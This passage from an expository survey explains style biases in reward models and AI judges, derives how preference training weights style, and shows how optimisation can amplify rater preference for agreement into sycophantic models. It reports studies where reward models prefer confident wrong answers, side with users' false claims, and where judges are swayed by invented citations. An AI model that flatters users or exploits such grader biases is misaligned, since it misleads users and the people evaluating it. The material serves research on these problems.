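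A second method is to regress preferences on style features. The best-known example is the style control that Arena's developers introduced in 2024. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\cdot(s_A - s_B)\big).$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two language models, $s_A$ and $s_B$ list features of their answers such as length and the number of headings, and the weights $\gamma$ show how much each feature affects the votes. The leaderboard can then rank the models by $\theta$, with the estimated effect of style removed. The same regression works on a reward model's choices.

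With this method, the estimated effect of style can include the effects of other things that vary with style but are missing from the formula. The model strengths account for each model's average quality, but not for whether a particular answer was unusually complete. If models write more when they have more to say, the weight on length includes the value of the extra content. AlpacaEval has a similar correction for length. Fein and colleagues warn that an adjustment estimated across all prompts may not hold for the answers to a particular prompt.

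The third method is to rewrite an answer so that only its style changes, then compare the scores. A language model does the rewriting, and it often changes more than it should. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel. One review full of typos had a score of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6, so the two-point increase can't be attributed to the opening alone.

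The researchers solve this by rewriting the answer twice. GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, and this version, which also had clean spelling, scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is sensible. When the researchers added typos to more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from simple comparisons and single rewrites moved away from zero, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

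Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature under study. Length may violate the first condition, because a model has to add something to make an answer longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting and includes a sample answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so it differs in substance as well as length.

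Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on the scores of the reward models they tested when they used double rewriting than when they simply compared long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues (2024), cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. Developers have since tried to remove length bias by curating their training data. Fein and colleagues tested whether this worked, using four recent reward models and an older one.

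Three of the recent models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training method but start from different language models. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, at the time of the study. The fourth recent model comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The older model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, uses a smaller type of network called DeBERTa.

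The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should rate the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

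The last two columns of the table show how often it did so. The first two show correlations between score and length on other data:

| Reward model | Correlation on RewardBench 2, all prompts | Correlation on AlpacaEval, within prompts | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
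| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward longer solutions. It does no better than chance when the solutions have similar lengths, and usually picks the correct one when it is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their accuracy drops by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct solution is verbose, so they often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting for the original bias.

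All five models nevertheless have a positive correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 (first column). This correlation alone does not show that they reward length, because good answers to varied questions are often longer. It is compatible with the penalty in the mathematics test, where the extra 300 words add little. That penalty may not be entirely for length, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose solutions may have introduced clumsy or mistaken steps, which a reward model should mark down.

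### Confidence and agreement with the user

To test expressed confidence, Fein and colleagues used fixed wording, which avoids the errors a model could introduce by rewriting the answers. The confident version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

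A reward model can reasonably score a confident correct answer above a hedged one. But it should score a hedged answer above a confident wrong one, even if the hedged answer is also wrong, because the hedge at least warns the reader. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time when the hedged answer was correct, and 0.7% of the time when it was wrong. There were exceptions, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time on one general-knowledge dataset.

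The preference for confident wording often depended little on whether the reward model ranked the answers to a question correctly. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the confident version of the correct answer higher for 99.7% of the questions where it had otherwise ranked the answers correctly, and for 98.6% of those where it had ranked them wrongly.

In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. They then correlated the highest-scoring label with whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly without a label. A well-calibrated model would score the high-confidence label highest on questions whose answers it ranks correctly, and the low-confidence label highest on the others.

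Agreement is a matter of substance and not style, but the same study measured it on the same models. The researchers kept only the questions that a reward model had ranked correctly, then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. The next table gives the results for confidence and agreement:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Correlation between preferred label and correctness | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
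|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 0.00 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 0.07 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 0.18 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.27 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.35 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Every model had ranked the answers to these questions correctly before the user suggested a wrong one, so the fourth column should be zero. But even the best model favored the user's wrong answer on almost a quarter of the questions. The rate also varies by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B favored 51% of the wrong suggestions in mathematics, but only 12% on the general-knowledge dataset.

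The last column is a useful check because a user's suggestion of the right answer shouldn't make a reward model abandon it. DeBERTa still abandoned it 40% of the time, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt disturbs its scores and that some of its apparent sycophancy is noise. The other models made far fewer errors in the last column than in the fourth, so the user's suggestion probably explains most of their agreement. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases with a simple change to the reward models' activations, but a similar change for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

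### The writing styles of model families

Much preference data consists of answers written by language models, so a reward model could learn to favour the habits of particular ones. Fein and colleagues tested for this with ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each model $m$, they calculated the log-probability of an answer per byte of text and subtracted the median for the other nine:

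$$s_m(y\mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p.$$

A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that all the models predict easily. The researchers then correlated this measure with the reward scores of 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts.

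The correlations were mostly weak. For each reward model, their average size was between 0.08 and 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. Some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to answers typical of Meta's old Llama 2 chat models, while DeBERTa gave these answers higher scores.

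In these results, reward models did not consistently favour the style of the language models they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B was built from Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlated less with that model's style (0.06) than with the style of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.17). These correlations also do not show that style caused the scores. For example, Llama 2 is less capable than its successors, so answers that resemble its writing may score lower because they are worse.

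### Lists and bold text

Lists are among the features that preference models favour most. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three AI judges on pairs of rewritten answers, and report an 89.5% preference for versions with a list, compared with 60.1% for longer versions.

More recent tests combine formatting and length. RM-Bench, an earlier benchmark, presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles, and in its hard setting the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on this test for five reward models, four of them from 2024. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 60% and averaged 52.5%, barely above guessing.

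Liu and colleagues also built a test from Arena votes in which people had preferred the shorter answer. Reward models agreed with those votes 33% of the time on average, and the newest model, a small member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, agreed 23% of the time. Other models in that series penalised long solutions in mathematics, so a bias against length in mathematics does not rule out a preference for it in ordinary conversation.

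The selection of the pairs partly explains the very low score of 23%. If people usually prefer longer answers on Arena, a reward model that has learned this will be right about most votes but wrong about the ones in this test. The result is good evidence that the reward models rely on length or something that goes with it, but it doesn't measure how often this leads to a mistake across all votes.

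### AI judges

Language models that judge by comparing two answers have some of the same biases as reward models. In the 2025 tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that these biases are especially worrying when a judge supplies the reward, because the model being trained may learn to exploit them.

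Newer judges do well when one answer is clearly wrong. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three of them on questions with known answers, using 500 examples for each bias. To test formatting, they gave the incorrect answer equations, headings and labelled steps, and left the correct one as plain text. To test confidence, they made the incorrect answer assertive and the correct one hesitant. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge still chose the correct answer under an ordinary prompt:

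| Feature that might mislead the judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Length | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 86.2 | 78.9 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |

Invented citations often misled the judges, but formatting and confidence rarely did. Citations are more than style, though, since a real one would be evidence for the answer. Some errors may also be unrelated to the added feature, because a judge that doesn't know the answer will sometimes choose wrongly anyway.

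The judges are newer than those in the 2025 tests, but the tasks also differ. Yin and colleagues gave the judges a factual error to find, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the substance of the two answers the same, so the judges had little except style to compare. Much preference data falls between these cases, with two acceptable answers of slightly different quality.

### From a slight preference in the labels to a strong one in the scores

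A reward model can favour a feature much more consistently than the people who labelled its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train their four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' reported preference for lists was 89.5%, and they disagreed with the majority of human judges about jargon more than half the time.

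Part of this difference comes from how scores are turned into choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.64, and a 54.4% preference to a difference of just 0.18. But when a reward model is used to pick between two answers, the one with the higher score always wins. If the answers are otherwise equal and jargon adds 0.18 points to one, that answer wins every time, not 54.4% of the time. Best-of-N selection also keeps the highest-scoring answer, so even a small and accurately learned preference can have a large effect on which answers are selected.

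People and reward models disagreed about whether some features made a response better or worse. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. On average, people slightly disliked the features that the reward models favoured. Both correlations come from the test pairs, so they do not directly compare the training labels with the trained model.

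*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports a more direct experiment, in which only the training data changed. A reward model trained on a filtered version of UltraFeedback preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the rate to 77.5%. For bold text, the rate was 61% after adding 0.14% and 88% after adding 0.7%. A small number of examples can therefore create a strong preference if they consistently favour one feature and little of the other data contradicts them.

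### When readers want the longer or better formatted answer

Some of these preferences may be correct, since style can be part of what makes an answer good. A numbered list, for example, is easier to follow than a paragraph when someone is assembling furniture. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people, like the reward models, tended to prefer the version with a list. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the five features. Training the reward models to dislike lists raised the disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%.

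For this reason, Fein and colleagues object to a reward model's use of length only when it makes the model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. This standard works well in mathematics but is harder to apply to advice or creative writing, where there may be no correct answer.

Human choices are not a perfect standard either. Most of the judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were online workers who received a dollar for a task expected to take three or four minutes. They could say which answer looked better, but they had not asked the question and did not have to use the answer. Still, readers' wishes do little to justify the high scores reward models give to jargon and vagueness. After training on examples that penalised these features, the models' agreement with people rose by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness.

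## Why correct labels and more data do not remove the reliance on style

Moya and colleagues showed mathematically that training a reward model generally puts weight on style, such as lists or confident wording, even when careful raters always pick the better answer and developers collect many more pairs. Better answers can still be warmer or longer when the labels are correct, and further pairs from the same source repeat the pattern. The analysis uses a simplified model, and in one important case the style weight disappears.

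### The assumptions

The analysis again models the reward as a weighted sum of features, but the features are fixed, so training changes only the weights. Some features describe substance and determine how good the answer is, and the rest describe style. Raters care only about substance, so changing only an answer's style never changes their preference.

Moya and colleagues also assume unlimited data, which removes errors due to a small sample. Finally, they assume the weights change so little during training that score differences between answers stay well below 1. The formulas then become simple enough to solve by hand.

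All but the last of these assumptions favor the developer. The result depends only on how the features of chosen and rejected answers differ, so it also applies to data in which every label is correct. Any remaining weight on style can't be due to careless raters or too few pairs.

### Mean bias and leakage

Preference training can put weight on style in two ways. The simpler one is mean bias, where preferred answers have more of the style on average than rejected ones. For example, people who write accurate answers may also format them carefully. The weight on formatting then rises from the first update, even though no rater chose an answer for its formatting.

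In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) describe a strong form of mean bias in a real language model. They trained the model on new documents, then built preference pairs from questions about them, with a reference answer as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the two answers agreed on the facts, so they differed mainly in length and wording. Standard DPO on these pairs lowered the probability of many correct answers and did not improve the model's accuracy.

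The other route is leakage, in which style differences vary with substance differences. Suppose chosen and rejected answers are equally warm on average, but the chosen answer tends to be the warmer of the two when it is much better in substance and the plainer when it is only slightly better. Warmth then carries information about how much the answers differ in substance, which is enough for training to give warmth a weight. That weight can be negative.

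### Solving for the weights

Let $d$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Two averages over all pairs determine the result:

$$m = \mathbb{E}[d], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top].$$

The vector $m$ contains the average difference in each feature. The diagonal of the matrix $S$ contains the average squared differences, and its other entries, called cross-moments, are the average products of the differences in two features. $S$ is uncentred, meaning the averages are not subtracted first, so the cross-moment of substance and style can be positive simply because chosen answers have more of both.

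The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z = w\cdot d$ is the score difference. When $z$ is small,

$$-\log\sigma(z) \approx \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}.$$

Averaging over all pairs gives

$$\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot m + \tfrac{1}{8}\,w^\top S\,w.$$

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, that is, where $\tfrac{1}{4}Sw = \tfrac{1}{2}m$. The learned weights are therefore

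$$w^* = 2\,S^{-1}m.$$

The factor of 2 affects the size of the weights but not the balance between substance and style. With one substance feature $c$ and one style feature $s$, ones on the diagonal of $S$, and a cross-moment of $r$, the formula becomes

$$S^{-1}m = \frac{1}{1-r^2}\begin{pmatrix} m_c - r\,m_s \\ m_s - r\,m_c \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row is the style weight. Its first term, $m_s$, comes from mean bias, and its second, $-r\,m_c$, comes from leakage. If $m_s$, $r$ and $m_c$ are all positive, the two terms have opposite signs, so mean bias and leakage partly or fully offset each other.

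### A worked example

Consider a dataset in which no label is wrong. In half the pairs, the chosen answer wins narrowly, with a substance advantage of 0.2, and in the other half it wins clearly, with an advantage of 1.4. The average advantage is 0.8 and the average square is 1. The style difference is +1 if the chosen answer is the warmer one and −1 if it is the plainer one. The table shows three versions of this dataset, all with a cross-moment of 0.5. The last two columns are the entries of $S^{-1}m$:

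| Chosen answer warmer in narrow wins | Chosen answer warmer in clear wins | Mean style difference | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 82% | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 55% | 85% | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 8% | 92% | 0.0 | 1.07 | −0.53 |

For the first version, the calculation is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.75 = 0.67 and (0.6 − 0.4)/0.75 = 0.27. The reward weights are twice as large, 1.33 for quality and 0.53 for warmth. If a plain answer is better than a warm one by 0.2, its score relative to the warm answer is 1.33 × 0.2 − 0.53 = −0.27, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. It makes this mistake on about 11% of its own training pairs, even though every label was correct.

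The approximate loss equals $(z-2)^2/8$ plus a constant, where $z$ is the score difference, so training moves every score difference toward 2. When the chosen answer is only slightly better in substance, the substance feature adds little to the score difference unless its weight is very large. Most chosen answers are also warmer, so a positive weight on warmth helps bring the difference closer to 2.

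In the third version, chosen and rejected answers are equally warm on average, yet the reward model learns to penalise warmth. The penalty lowers the score difference in most clear wins and raises it in most narrow ones, which brings both closer to 2. Balancing the average length or warmth of chosen and rejected answers therefore does not ensure that a reward model is neutral. This may be one way that correcting for length goes too far, which Fein and colleagues suspect happened with recent reward models that penalise long solutions in mathematics.

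### When the two routes cancel

The style weight is zero only if mean bias and leakage cancel exactly, which here requires a mean style difference of 0.4. Moya and colleagues point out that almost any change to the averages would stop them from cancelling, so they call a nonzero style weight the generic result.

However, exact cancellation is less of a coincidence than this suggests, because it happens in any dataset where the average style difference is a fixed multiple $k$ of the substance difference. Then $m_s = k\,m_c$ and the cross-moment is $k$ times the average squared substance difference, so the two terms in the style weight are equal and cancel. In the second version of the dataset, $k = 0.5$ because the average style difference is 0.1 in narrow wins and 0.7 in clear wins, half the substance difference in each case.

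This proportional relationship is common in simple statistical models. For example, it holds whenever the feature differences between two randomly ordered answers follow a joint Gaussian distribution and raters judge only by substance. In such cases, correct labels and enough data do remove the style weight, at least once training has converged.

The pessimistic result therefore requires some departure from this case. Style may vary unevenly with substance, as in the first and third versions of the dataset. Style may also influence raters, or the model's features may capture substance imperfectly, so that style helps make up for what they miss. All three are likely in real preference data, but the formula doesn't show how large their effects are.

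The two routes may not cancel early in training, even when they eventually do. The first update is proportional to $m$, so in the second version of the dataset the style weight initially grows half as fast as the substance weight. If training follows the approximate loss in very small steps, the style weight peaks at 0.31, when the substance weight is 0.98, and then falls back to zero. Stopping near that peak would leave a considerable reliance on style.

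One simulation by Moya and colleagues shows a similar pattern. The labels depended only on substance, but the style features were correlated with it. Over 15,000 training steps, the style weights rose above the level the formula predicts, then drifted down, but were still above it at the end. The researchers attribute this to score differences that grew too large for the approximation. Slow cancellation could also have contributed.

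### Why beta does not favour substance

The same calculation applies to DPO. There, the score difference is $z = \beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot d$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the language model's own feature weights from those of the reference model. The product $\beta\tilde\theta$ takes the place of $w$, so

$$\beta\,\tilde\theta = 2\,S^{-1}m, \qquad \tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,S^{-1}m.$$

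Beta sets how strongly the language model is pulled toward the reference model, and it does not affect the reward weights. In the first version of the dataset, these are 1.33 for substance and 0.53 for style. The corresponding changes to the language model are 13.3 for substance and 5.3 for style if beta is 0.1, and 1.33 and 0.53 if beta is 1. A higher beta makes both changes smaller, but the style change is still 40% as large as the substance change.

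### Why more pairs may not help

A larger sample gives more accurate estimates of $m$ and $S$ but does not change their true values. Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall after deployment into two parts. The first is estimation error, which shrinks toward zero as the number of pairs grows. The second comes from the difference between the training data and the situations where people use the model, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not reduce it.

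A style weight does harm only when the relationship between warmth and quality changes. In the first version of the dataset, the chosen answer scores 1.39 higher on average, and style contributes 0.32 of that. If better answers are no longer warmer on average after deployment, the average advantage falls to 1.07. If better answers are instead plainer by the same amount, it falls to 0.75. Even without a reversal, differences in warmth make the ranking less reliable because they raise the scores of some worse answers.

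The researchers tested the effect of more data by training a small neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 preference pairs. They gave each simulated answer a hidden quality value and generated substance and style features from that value. A second network with fixed random weights then mixed the features, so the network in training had no direct access to either kind. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

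When the researchers reversed the correlation between style and quality in the test pairs, the network chose the better answer about 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew 64-fold, but rose when the researchers added ties whose answers differed in style.

The design made style an unusually useful shortcut. One style feature tracked the hidden quality with a noise level of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for each substance feature. A network that predicted the training preferences as well as possible would have relied heavily on that style feature, and more data of the same kind would not have changed this.

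The researchers also sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the lower-quality answer was sometimes labeled as better. The experiment is good evidence that more data does not remove a shortcut that predicts quality better than the substance features do. It is weaker evidence about less predictive cues, such as the lists in the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

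### Where the assumptions may fail in language models

The approximation replaces the sigmoid with the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$, where $z$ is the score difference. The line is off by less than 0.02 when $z$ is between −1 and 1, and by about 0.12 when $z$ is 2. Real training often produces score differences far above 1. In the first Qwen3-8B run with DPO, the score difference reached 7.13, for which the line gives a probability of 228%.

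For larger differences, Moya and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the balance between style and substance unchanged. The corrected formula matched the size of the style weights in a simulation where the labels depended on both, but the balance is not guaranteed to stay the same in general.

Small score differences are also hard to explain if the labels are correct. In the worked example, the formula gives an average difference of 1.39, so its weights only illustrate the mechanism. With the exact loss and no wrong labels, training could always reduce the loss by increasing the substance weight. In the first version of the dataset, the style weight would level off at about 0.64 while the substance weight kept growing, and the reward model would eventually rank every pair correctly. In practice, training usually stops much earlier,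 and real labels contain mistakes that limit how large the weights get.

A language model can also change its features during training. *Selective Tie Learning* acknowledges that its linear theory no longer applies once a nonlinear network hides the separation between substance and style. A short period of fine-tuning may mostly adjust the weights on existing features, in which case the theory could remain a fair approximation. But a large model could learn that warmth matters for an anxious user and not for a question about geography, which a single weight on warmth cannot express. This flexibility might reduce the reliance on style, or let the model learn more complicated shortcuts.

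For their language model, Yamamoto and Kawahara use a different simplification, which is that the change in each pair's log-probability gap is approximately a factual part plus a style part that is the same for every pair. This is plausible for their data, because the chosen answers share a template and one model wrote all the rejected answers, but it is less plausible for answers from many writers. Their mathematical result also covers only the start of training, before the model has moved away from the reference model.

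The assumption that raters ignore style is also unrealistic, because people often prefer lists. Moya and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial data, where they know which features matter. In one test with such data, a small language model chose between hotels. They have not yet measured how much mean bias and leakage contribute to the style preferences of models trained on ordinary human comparisons.

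## How a bias among raters becomes a sycophantic model

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, although in recent data the preference is small and often justified. Training can turn even a small preference into a much larger change in a model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically that whether this happens depends on what raters prefer when the user is wrong and on how strongly developers optimise the model for the learned reward.

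### Evidence that raters favour agreement

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the workers' held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

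With the other features equal, a single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. This matching feature covered both answers that suited a user's tastes and answers that repeated a user's mistake. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

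In a second experiment, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The researchers made the sycophantic answers unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers were more detailed, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. The model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

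In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) analysed HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. They used a language model to rate how far each answer challenged or validated the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's classification of answers as sycophantic or not matched the human majority in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

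The table shows how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out pairs in which the two answers were equally agreeable:

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable, excluding equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
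| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is reasonable. When a factual claim was valid, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally reward flattery. However, raters in Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral or personal claims, which is one of the cases where agreement does harm.

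Experiments suggest that users also tend to prefer sycophantic systems. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers received higher quality ratings and made people more willing to use the system again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

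People may dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so there may have been little to gain from more agreement.

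### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

Shapira and colleagues start with a fixed reward and ask what optimisation does to the rate of agreement. Consider a prompt in which the user states something false. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Its rate of agreement is therefore

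$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Subtracting the reference model's own rate of agreement gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections. Shapira and colleagues write the formula with $e^{\beta r}$ because their beta is the inverse of the one used here. In their paper, a larger beta means stronger optimisation, while in these formulas it keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

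Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers agree with the user, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and beta is 1. Agreeing answers then have a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$ and corrections a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34. Agreeing answers contribute 0.54 of it, so the new rate of agreement is 0.54/1.34, or about 40%. The covariance formula gives the same increase, 0.275/1.34 = 0.205.

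The same result can be expressed as odds. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the average weight of agreeing answers to the average weight of corrections. Here, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68.

If optimisation is weak, meaning that beta is large compared with the differences in reward, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Writing $p$ for the reference model's rate of agreement, the change becomes approximately

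$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the bars denote average rewards. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the example, this approximation predicts an increase of 16 percentage points, compared with the exact 20. With a beta of 10, both give 1.6.

A model that almost never agrees with false claims is nearly immune, as Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor $p(1-p)$, but only if optimisation is not too strong. If the reference model agrees 1% of the time, the one-point advantage raises agreement to 2.7% with a beta of 1, but to 99.5% with a beta of 0.1. Real training might not get that far, because the model would rarely produce the agreeing answers it needs to learn from.

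The formula for best-of-N selection is similar, but it depends only on how the answers rank. If agreeing answers always outscore corrections, even by a tiny amount, the selected answer is a correction only when all N drafts are corrections. If each draft has a 20% chance of agreeing with the user, the selected answer agrees 59% of the time with four drafts and 97% of the time with sixteen.

### From raters' choices to a gap in reward

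Where does the difference in reward come from? Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. For each such pair, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Their bias statistic is the average over mixed pairs drawn from the reference model's answers:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{1-P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}\right].$$

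Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If the formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B(x)$ therefore equals the gap in average reward. The one-point gap in the example corresponds to raters preferring agreement 73% of the time.

The next table combines the two steps. It assumes that the reference model agrees 20% of the time, that the preference is the same for every mixed pair, and that training reaches the optimum:

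| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Gap in reward | Agreement, beta 1 | Agreement, beta 0.2 | Agreement, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 26% | 61% | 90% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 40% | 97% | over 99% |

If raters prefer agreement 59% of the time, training with a beta of 0.1 produces a model that agrees with false claims 90% of the time. A similar preference for corrections has the opposite effect, as the first row shows. The 52% and 59% rows match the overall rates in the three human datasets, but they are not forecasts for models trained on those data, because many of the users' claims were valid.

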